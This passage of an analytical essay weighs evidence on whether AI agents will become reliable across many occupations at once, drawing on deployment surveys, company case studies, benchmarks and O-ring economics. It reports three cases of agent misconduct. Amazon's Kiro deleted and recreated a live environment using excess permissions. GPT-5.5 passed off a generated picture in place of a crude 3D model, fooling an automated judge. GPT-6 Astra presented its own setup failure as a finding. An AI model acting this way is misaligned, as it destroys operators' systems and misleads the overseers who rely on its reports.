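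Tests help an agent on the job as well as in training. In March 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, had a coding agent try to speed up Liquid, a program for building web pages. Hundreds of people had already worked on Liquid over 20 years. The agent ran about 120 experiments, and it could use the 974 tests that Liquid's programmers had already written to check whether a change broke something. Liquid's main operations became 53% faster. Few offices have automatic checks like these for handling a complaint or planning a budget.

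Programmers' version control software also keeps every earlier version of the code, so they can undo a bad change, which makes skipping a review less risky. Amplifying sampled 268 agent-written pull requests that established projects accepted around August 2026, and 56% had no reviewer other than the author. The author may well have read the code first, so this isn't full automation. Most of the pull requests by Cursor and GitHub Copilot had a second reader, while most of those by Codex and Devin did not.

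Agents also learned from the huge amount of code on the internet, which helps most with common kinds of program. When Karpathy's project departed from standard practice, the models of 2025 kept mistaking it for a standard project. Many companies' internal procedures are also unusual, and no one has published them.

### How closely do people supervise agents?

The best evidence outside programming comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that ran agents and surveyed 306 people who built them. They focused on the 86 survey responses about agents that already had real users, either in full deployment or in a trial. The agents were used in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services.

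Of the developers who answered the question, 68% said their agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Short runs make sense when errors compound, because a person who checks the work every ten steps can stop an early mistake from spoiling later steps. Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed-off copy of the system with strict automatic tests.

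People did most of the checking of agents' work. Of the 31 developers who described their methods, 74% relied on human judgement, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the output. The coding teams could compile and test what their agents wrote, but a team in insurance learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

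Asked for their top priority, 38% of developers chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. These figures give limited support to the premise that little besides reliability keeps companies from leaving work to agents. The people who answered were mostly engineers, whose job is the technical part, and their agents had already reached users. A company whose lawyers had stopped an agent in the planning stage would not appear among the 86. Pan and colleagues also recruited largely through their own networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all companies.

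Their survey closed just before the change in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of how customers used Anthropic's models in the months before and after that change. In Claude Code, the typical turn, from the user's instruction until the agent stopped, stayed at about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

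That growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already have worked alone for longer than people let them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Anthropic sells these models, so it has a reason to find that customers could use them more. Even so, the smooth rise is hard to explain if users hand over work as soon as a model can do it. People seem to need time to build trust. New users let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

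Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Software engineering accounted for almost half, and no other field for more than a few per cent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Claude classified the actions without access to what happened to the output afterwards, so people may have reviewed more of it. If the figures are roughly right, companies in early 2026 mostly used agents for work where a high error rate is acceptable.

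A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and about 20% of those on how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average. That is close to the limit most developers in Pan's study had set, though the two studies count differently, and the later one excludes agents that run without a user present.

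The user's knowledge of the subject also mattered in these sessions. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand. Sessions with novices reached verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as a passed test, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or better. Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else. An accountant who knows exactly what a reconciliation must catch can now direct an agent to write the program for it, but someone without that knowledge will get much less from the same model.

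### Groundwork in banks, utilities and factories

In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (November 2026), the data scientist Ben Lorica reviewed recent deployments outside the technology industry. He reported that getting agents into use often depended on earlier work to clean up data, document processes and improve internal software. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years merging customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent to answer fans. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, built its assistant on a catalogue of internal services that it had maintained for years.

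The gains could be large where the groundwork existed. Trane Technologies connected an agent to live data from heating and cooling equipment, and in an internal test a 20-minute diagnosis took about 20 seconds. Most such figures come from vendors or the companies themselves, and Lorica advises some scepticism about them. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI trials had never reached wide use, a figure that is more convincing because it is less flattering. In response, it built one platform for all its teams so that new agents could share access controls and monitoring.

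People also kept the final decision in the more consequential cases. At the utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations of the power grid, but engineers check what comes out and decide what to do. Staff at DBS Bank are responsible for the analysis in credit memos, which they prepare with the help of chains of 70 to 80 agents. The ride-hailing company Lyft gives its AI customer-service agents more freedom in solving problems, but sends cases involving fraud or safety to people.

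These delays are a problem for the common-threshold view only if they last. Two years of merging records would spread adoption out considerably, since some companies are much better prepared than others at the start. But a company has to do most of this work only once, and many have already begun. If a much more reliable model arrived in 2028, more firms would be ready to use it than if it had arrived in 2025.

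### Did companies lose trust in the summer of 2026?

VentureBeat's surveys of business technology staff seem to show companies becoming less willing to drop human review of agents' work, although greater reliability should make them more willing. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on companies that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% of them either already let agents make some changes to live systems on the strength of automatic tests alone or were preparing to within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

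The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and these respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The July and August surveys also had different respondents. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group, but the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

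Use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which also suggests that the two groups differed in more than seniority, since companies normally adopt tools more slowly. In an earlier wave, described by Machine Learning Times, the share allowing or preparing to allow unreviewed changes was about two-thirds. That share varied widely across the three waves, so they provide little evidence that trust collapsed. In August, only 32% of the agent-using companies already allowed any unreviewed changes, and only for selected low-risk agents or changes.

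Among August respondents whose companies test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one AI agent or feature pass those tests and then fail in front of a customer within the past year. Such a company has good reason to keep a reviewer even if its agents have improved, because it can't tell from its own tests how reliable they are.

### Three companies that changed course

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption to a system that shows customers what its services cost. Engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to people quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Two people must normally approve Kiro's changes, but *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* explains that the agent had its operator's permissions,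 which were broader than they should have been. Amazon described the event as extremely limited and blamed the user.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors and said safeguards for new uses of AI were "not yet fully established". Junior and mid-level engineers then needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon has said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it, while CNBC reported that someone had removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting.

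Ford had expected AI supplied with its design requirements to produce high-quality vehicles. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, called this a mistake. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* reports that Ford's AI systems were poor at spotting problems early in development because many veteran engineers had left before the company recorded what they knew. Ford brought in about 350 experienced engineers, who now train younger staff and, according to Motor1, help reprogram the AI. In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mass-market brands in a leading survey of new-car quality.

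MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* reports that the 350 include new hires and that the number covers three years, so some of the failures must date from well before today's agents. Headlines had presented this as a company rehiring 350 people whom AI had replaced. Ford hasn't given up on AI, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that it also wants the veterans to help it get more out of the technology.

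The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, about two-thirds of the total and equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff. Just over a year later, its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company began testing remote human agents so that customers could always reach a person. The Chinese outlet 字母榜's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on employers who regret AI layoffs, attributes this to parts of the job that no script covers, such as calming an angry customer or judging when a complaint should go to a manager.

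Such regrets may be common. The same article cites a February 2026 survey by Careerminds, a company that sells services to firms making layoffs. It covered 600 HR staff who had taken part in layoffs. In 54.6% of companies, the cuts had not been worthwhile, because AI needed more human supervision than expected. About a third of the companies that had cut jobs because of AI had since refilled more than half of those jobs.

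### What would a more reliable model have fixed?

The three cases have different causes, and a better model would have helped with some more than others.

| Company | What went wrong | Main causes | Would a more reliable model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | An agent deleted a working system, with access it should not have had | Model error, poor integration | Probably, but the excess access would have remained |
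| Ford | AI quality checks lacked the veterans' knowledge | Missing context | Not unless someone supplied the knowledge |
| Klarna | The company relied too heavily on AI for customer service | Model error, missing context, customers' wish to reach a person | Partly |

Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of interviews. In seven of the 20 cases, the team lacked good enough tests for its field and had to rely on experts while it wrote them. In five, the agent made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when it had to combine different kinds of data. Five cases, including some already counted, involved old systems whose security and compliance rules limited what the agent could do. Of these problems, a better model most directly helps with complex tasks. Switching models sometimes causes trouble at first, because teams tune their instructions and tests to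 one model's behavior. One team kept running old models because newer ones broke its agent.

Liability was not the main reason for any of the three reversals, perhaps because a firm that fears a lawsuit never hands the work over. DBS's credit analysts and Lyft's fraud cases are probably better examples of liability holding firms back. Greater reliability reduces how often a firm would have to pay for a mistake, and the cost formula suggests this will be enough to justify using agents for many tasks. It does not settle who is responsible for the remaining mistakes, and a bank may have to work that out with its regulator before it removes the analyst.

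Supporters of the common-threshold view can reply that better models increasingly do the preparation. Lovelace, a company that prepares data for AI, told Lorica that it had cut some projects from months to days. At Grand Isle Shipyard, an operations executive with no background in IT built about 20 agents for safety and compliance. In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent on running software, including installing and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If this continues, one general improvement could make agents more reliable and shorten the preparation that has kept companies waiting.

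The reply is strong where the obstacle is tedious work on records and software, but weaker where the missing knowledge exists only in people's heads, as at Ford. An agent can interview a veteran engineer, but the company has to find that engineer and pay for the time. Preparing a company's systems also requires wide access to them, and Amazon's outage shows the damage an agent can do with such access. Companies will probably grant it only after they have trusted agents with less, so the groundwork can't speed up as soon as the models are able to do it.

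## Is AI reaching a professional standard in many occupations at once?

Companies may keep a person in charge of work that AI could already do alone, so their choices can't show when AI becomes good enough to do it. A more direct test is to give AI work from many occupations and ask people who know that work whether they would accept the result. Researchers have tried this with short written tasks from across the economy, whole freelance projects, and the daily work of one research institute. If the common-threshold view is right, AI's success rate should jump in many occupations at about the same time.

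### Written tasks from 22 kinds of job

The broadest of these tests comes from MIT. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time on 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks, and the results so far cover 6,648 of these. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long, with all the information needed to do it. Five models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, then answered each example in at most 700 words.

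People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant that it was also as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant that it was better. Of 60,845 ratings, 60% were at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% were 9.

Mertens and colleagues asked which of two patterns AI progress follows. In a "crashing wave", AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. A small improvement then takes AI from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, and changes little for the rest. In a "rising tide", the success rate falls gently with length, and each improvement raises it somewhat for tasks of every length. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026), Mertens compares the second pattern to standing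 on a beach where "we see the water rising around everyone, step by step".

The study found that newer models beat older ones by about the same margin on short and long tasks, and by similar margins in most fields. For a task ten times as long, the chance of an acceptable answer fell only from 60% to about 53%. When the researchers reanalysed METR's data, which are mostly on software, the slope for task length was four times as steep, which would lower a 60% chance to about 34%.

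On the common-threshold view, change would be sudden, like the wave, and broad, like the tide. The MIT results support the claim that progress is broad, as one would expect if errors have shared causes, but they count against the claim that it is sudden.

Douglas had expected the next increase in model size to bring the extra nine of reliability that long tasks need. But in this study, models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need further training in combining the parts of a long task.

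### How fast is the tide?

In the MIT study, the length of task that the leading models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which was faster than in METR's study. But their success rate on tasks of a given length rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, it rose from 60% in the spring of 2024 to just over 70% in the summer of 2025.

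Both figures can be true because success hardly depends on task length, so a slight rise in success at every length makes the longest task AI can do at a given success rate much longer. An employer who required 80% success instead of 70% would have had to limit AI to tasks of about five minutes instead of an hour and a half. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

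In their fitted trend, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a factor of about 1.5 each year. At that pace, AI would need almost 11 years to go from 10% to 90% success on a given task. The simple formula *p*ⁿ, combined with METR's recent pace, gave 16 months.

The trend would also spread out the dates at which AI meets the standards of different occupations. Once the success rate is high, multiplying the odds of success by 1.5 each year removes about a third of the remaining failures annually, so a tenfold reduction takes between five and six years. If one field tolerates only a tenth of the error rate that another does, AI would meet its standard five to six years later, rather than the one to three years later that METR's horizons suggest.

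If the trend continues, leading models will give acceptable answers on 88–97% of these tasks by 2030. In the earlier cost example, an error rate of 3–12% would usually be low enough to do without the human when a mistake costs $500, but too high when it costs $50,000. Mertens and colleagues treat their projection as an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as fast as they have. But the newest model they tested came out in August 2025, so their data can't show whether progress has sped up since then.

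### How far apart are the fields?

The study grouped occupations into 22 job families. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, and every family except legal was above 54%.

| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
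| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

These gaps are small. If every family improved at the pace of the leading models, legal work would reach the present level of maintenance work in about two years. Raising the share of answers rated 9 from 27% to 60% would take longer, more than three years at the same pace. So when employers accept AI's work could depend more on the quality they need than on their field.

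The ranking of the fields is only a rough guide. The 69% for maintenance covers only tasks with a substantial written part, so it doesn't measure whether AI can repair a boiler. The legal figure is based on only 600 ratings, and people with legal experience may be stricter judges.

The study also has no human baseline, because the workers rated only AI answers. Nobody knows what share of answers from experienced colleagues they would have accepted. If that share were 75%, a model at 70% would be nearly as good as a person, but if it were 98%, the model would be far behind.

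Inconsistent ratings could also make AI progress look slower than it is, and make success rates seem to fall less steeply as tasks get longer. Suppose one rating in five is no better than a coin toss. A perfect model would then score 90% and a useless one 10%, so any real change would look smaller. Mertens and colleagues did check whether errors in the recorded task times could hide a slope as steep as METR's. They consider this implausible, because the times would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. That check doesn't cover errors in the ratings, and people often can't tell from reading an answer whether it would work in practice.

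The largest gap between this test and a real job is that each prompt contained everything the model needed. The models didn't have to find a file, ask a colleague or operate a program. Many failures in offices come from missing information, and the study's design excludes them.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes some of what the MIT study leaves out. The researchers bought finished work from freelancers, along with the client's instructions and files. The 240 projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours.

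An AI agent receives the same instructions and files as a human professional and has to deliver finished work. Three people compare it with the professional's version. The project counts as automated if most of them judge that the AI's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agreed with one another 94% of the time.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliveries, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The few successes included sound effects for a video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

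Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so today's best rate is probably higher. With so few projects, chance alone could move Fable 5's rate by four or five percentage points in either direction.

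Better models account for only part of the increase. The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with the data company Scale AI, also gave the newer agents a better setup. They had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one and more than 30 professional programs for work such as video editing and 3D design. A second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run, so even the comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 reflects a difference in budget as well as in the models.

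The source of the gain may not matter much to the question of a common threshold. The same reviewing agent and set of programs served both architects' and sound engineers' work. If such additions raise success in many fields, they are general improvements too, even though nobody trained a new model.

The odds of success also rose much faster than in the MIT study, about sevenfold in under eight months compared with a trend of 50% a year. Two more sevenfold increases in the odds would bring the automation rate to about 90%. That figure extrapolates from a single change, which partly reflects a better setup and a bigger budget, so it isn't a forecast. But it is a reason not to treat the MIT study's slower trend as settled.

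The index leaves out much remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with a client, such as tutoring, and work done in teams. They also excluded work that their web-based viewer couldn't easily display, such as programming the parts of a website that run on a server. Agents do best at programming, so the index may understate what they can do in remote work as a whole. On the other hand, the agents never had to cope with real clients, who change their minds and answer questions late.

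### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the human working time increased. If the risk of failure were instead constant for each hour of human working time, an agent that succeeds on 15.8% of projects that take a human 11.5 hours would succeed on 62% of three-hour projects and fewer than one in 1,000 46-hour projects.

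It attributes this to human time being a poor measure of difficulty for AI when the work is so varied. A skilled musician can transcribe a tune quickly, and a tester can quickly tell whether a real-time game plays well, but current models can't do either. Yet they can finish in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours.

The MIT study provides similar evidence. In about half of its job families, there was no clear link between the length of a task and the chance of an acceptable answer. In personal care, engineering, computing and management, longer tasks were clearly harder, but length made much less difference than in METR's tests.

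Errors may still accumulate within a field. If the index's short projects come mostly from fields where AI is weak and its long ones from fields where it is strong, the effects of field and length could cancel out. Even the best model had only 38 successes, too few to measure the effect of length precisely. But the finding rules out a single chain-of-steps formula for all remote work, which the argument for a common threshold often relies on.

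### An automated judge that was too generous

Paying three people to judge every project is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do it. The agent opened both versions in the right programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of earlier models' projects, as human judges had. They then used it to judge two newer models' work.

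| Model | Human judges accepted | Automated judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects. The true shares are higher if the judge failed any project that people accepted.

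In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed the mismatch, but an AI judge that uses 3D software poorly may look only at the picture. The Center for AI Safety concludes that AI judges share the weaknesses of the AI workers they assess.

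A judge that works in every field would make automation easier in all of them, and this is one of the few attempts to build one for such varied work. The judge seemed accurate on earlier models but failed when the models improved, perhaps because their mistakes had become harder to see. That should worry employers, because checks tuned on last year's agent could fail in the same way after an upgrade. The reviewing agent that helped the models improve their work shows that an imperfect checker can still be useful, as long as nobody relies on it for the final decision.

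### One institute tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

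In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch staff graded AI models' work against the requirements they would set for a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of those requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every finished task or sent it back for revision.

Two failures in the missing third had different causes. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. One wrong setting at the start spoiled the conclusion, which is largely consistent with the compounding argument. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, included so much information that readers would have struggled to find the point. No single slip explains that result, because the model had seen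 many examples of the style but had not picked up what made them work.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general AI ability, met the standard for employees.

One kind of work, basic chart-making, did reach the standard. Epoch had planned to include a chart-making task but removed it because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

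Removing the task was sensible, but if Epoch removes every task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails, and the average score will understate progress. The number of tasks removed would be a better measure, and so far Epoch has removed one. Eleven tasks from a single employer also can't represent other occupations. Epoch's staff know AI's weaknesses unusually well, so they may notice faults that a typical manager would miss.

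### Why a score of 65% can mean no finished work

If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each of them 65% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. To meet all ten half the time, it would have to meet each one about 93% of the time. Bricken's explanation of sudden abilities therefore applies to the quality of a single piece of work as well as to a chain of steps.

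Hong and colleagues suspect that the models have met the easier requirements first, in which case their readiness for a task depends on the last few requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. These remaining requirements differ from task to task. A chart needs correct data and readable labels, whereas an experiment also needs someone to notice that a surprising result comes from a mistake in the setup. If every task had requirements of the same difficulty, the models would become usable for many tasks together.

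Mollick (2026), who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, gives a similar impression in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still finds it far behind people in important parts of many tasks. He thinks these gaps no longer come from simple errors. This is one user's judgement, but if he is right, a model that makes fewer simple errors won't necessarily close the gaps.

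### Why the results are so far apart

The newest models tested on freelance projects did much worse than older models did on the MIT tasks. Differences between the tests explain the gap better than differences between the models.

| Test | Typical time for a person | What the AI received | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 2.75 hours (median) | A prompt with all the information | Usable without edits | 60% of answers, all models together |
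| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours (median) | A client's instructions and files | At least as good as a professional's work | 15.8% of projects, best model |
| Epoch AI | Not directly comparable | A new employee's background information | Epoch's standard for its staff | None of the 11 tasks |

The AI succeeded less often when it had to find or combine information, when it had to deliver finished files instead of text, and when its work was judged against a particular professional's. Length probably doesn't explain the lower success on the projects. They took people longer, but length made little difference within either of the two larger tests.

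AI's results depend heavily on which tasks are tested. An earlier test, OpenAI's GDPval, compares AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. In 2025, when no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the freelance projects, models were already close to matching people on GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval concentrates on kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. AI thus came close to a professional standard in many occupations at almost the same time, but only in this shared work. Hong and colleagues point out that the effects on the economy have been growing more slowly than the test scores. They suggest this is because work that meets only two-thirds of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest.

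Price may further delay automation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effects of AI are already very uneven across the economy and will become more so, partly because many tasks aren't worth the cost of the best models. For example, half of the freelance projects cost $200 or less, so an AI budget of $150 per project leaves little to save on them, even if the AI does the work perfectly.

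These tests are better evidence that AI is improving at a similar rate across occupations than that it is reaching a professional standard in many of them at once. New models improved answers by similar amounts in most of the MIT study's job families. In the freelance projects, Fable 5's ring design, animated advertisement and floor plan were all visibly better than those of earlier models, although they came from three different trades. Such broad progress is hard to explain if each field needs its own fixes. But none of the three pieces was good enough for a client to accept, and the work that has met that standard so far is a scattered mix of charts, logos, sound effects and short reports.

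If many occupations shared a common threshold, one new model would bring a large share of the remaining work up to the professional standard within a few months, across fields with little in common. The closest case so far is the move from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, which raised the number of acceptable freelance projects from 20 to 38. A larger budget contributed to that increase, and 202 projects were still left for people to do.

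## If tasks become reliable one by one, can whole jobs still change suddenly?

AI can get better at tasks gradually and still change jobs suddenly. If a job needs every task done well, the employer needs a person until AI can do the last one well. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned.

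In Kremer's model, making a product takes several tasks, and the quality of each task is the share of the product's value that the worker preserves while doing it. A worker with a quality of 95% might ruin one product in 20 and do the rest perfectly, or might take 5% off the value of every product. The qualities multiply, so nine tasks at 95% leave 63% of the full value on average, and nine at 99% leave 91%. This is the same arithmetic as *p*ⁿ, applied to the tasks in a job instead of the steps in a task.

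Because the qualities multiply, doing one task better is worth more when the others go well. Raising a single task from 95% to 99% adds 2.7 percentage points to the product's value if the other eight tasks are at 95%, and 3.7 points if they are at 99%. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, applied this idea to automation in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes his argument that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the steps that people still do become more valuable.

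### What happens to the person who keeps the rest?

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb added the worker's time to this model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among a job's tasks, and each task's quality is proportional to the time it gets. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality for a fixed price. If it does, the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better.

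The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the case where the worker starts by giving every task equal time. If machines take over *j* of *n* tasks, and do each one *m* times as well as the worker used to, output changes by a factor of:

*m*ʲ × (*n*/(*n* − *j*))ⁿ⁻ʲ

The table applies this to a job with four tasks.

| Tasks that machines do | Worker's time for each remaining task | Output if machines match the worker's original quality | Lowest machine quality at which output doesn't fall |
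|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1.3 times as much | 2.4 times | 42% of the worker's |
| 2 of 4 | 2 times | 4 times | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 4 times | 4 times | 63% |
| 4 of 4 | None left | Unchanged | 100% |

Automating the first of four tasks can raise output even if the machine does it only half as well as the worker did, because the worker then has a third more time for each of the other three. But once machines do three tasks, the worker spends all day on the fourth and does it four times as well as before. To replace the worker without losing output, a machine has to do the fourth task that well, because one that only matched the worker's original quality would cut output to a quarter.

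As long as the firm needs someone for the last task, better machines can make that person more productive and usually better paid. Once it doesn't, the wage is harder to predict. Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the worker may become more valuable just as the firm gets a realistic alternative. Autor (2026) describes the same change for a whole economy in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. The value of labour grows with output while people do some essential part of the work, but once machines can do everything, labour is worth only the computing it saves.

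Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none at all. Suppose each machine in the four-task job costs 1.45 times what the job originally produced. One machine adds 1.37 times the original output, so buying one would lose money. Two machines cost 2.9 times the original output but add 3 times, so buying two would be profitable. If the price of each machine had fallen gradually from 1.55 times the original output, the firm would have gone from no machines straight to two.

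The gains in the table are too large for most real jobs, because quality in this model rises with time without limit. An accountant who already gets 95% of tax returns right can't get four times as many right. Workers may also use the time they save to work less. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which is based on a survey, finds that workers use the technology to cut their active hours where the amount they must produce is fixed. Both points suggest that the worker's value rises less than the table shows. But the job could still end suddenly, because the firm needs someone until AI can do the last task and may need nobody after that.

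Firms' incentives make the final change more abrupt. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, automating this one saves the firm some of that person's time, but if it is the only task left, automating it saves the whole wage. A reader of Imas's post inferred that firms might invest little until nearly every task in a job could be automated, and then automate the whole job overnight.

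### When would many occupations change together?

If a job needs every task done well, AI can take it over only when it is good enough at the task it learns last. If many occupations had the same last task, AI could take them over at about the same time once it became reliable at that task. Here is an invented example with three occupations, each made up of one specialist task and dealing with clients.

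| Occupation | AI masters the specialist task | Job opens if AI masters client contact in year 8 | Job opens if AI masters client contact in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Year 2 | Year 8 | Year 2 |
| Insurance claims handler | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 4 |
| Paralegal | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 6 |

All three occupations share a task in both cases, but they change together only if that task is the last one AI learns to do reliably. The example also assumes that one advance makes AI good enough with every kind of client, and that similar error rates are acceptable in all three occupations.

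This is a weaker version of the common-threshold view, and some of the evidence against the stronger version doesn't rule it out. AI could become reliable at most tasks gradually, and in a different order in each field, as long as it improved at the last task in every field at once.

Checking finished work could plausibly be that task. In a version of Kremer's model where work passes through several stages, the most reliable workers end up in the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more value. Rembrandt let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, then painted the face and hands himself. Firms that use AI have the same reason to keep people at the end of the process.

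*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, and a person checks only the final result. For example, AI might find the data, analyse them and draft a report, which a data scientist would then check. In the model, checking takes the same time for a long chain as for a short one, but a long chain is more likely to fail.

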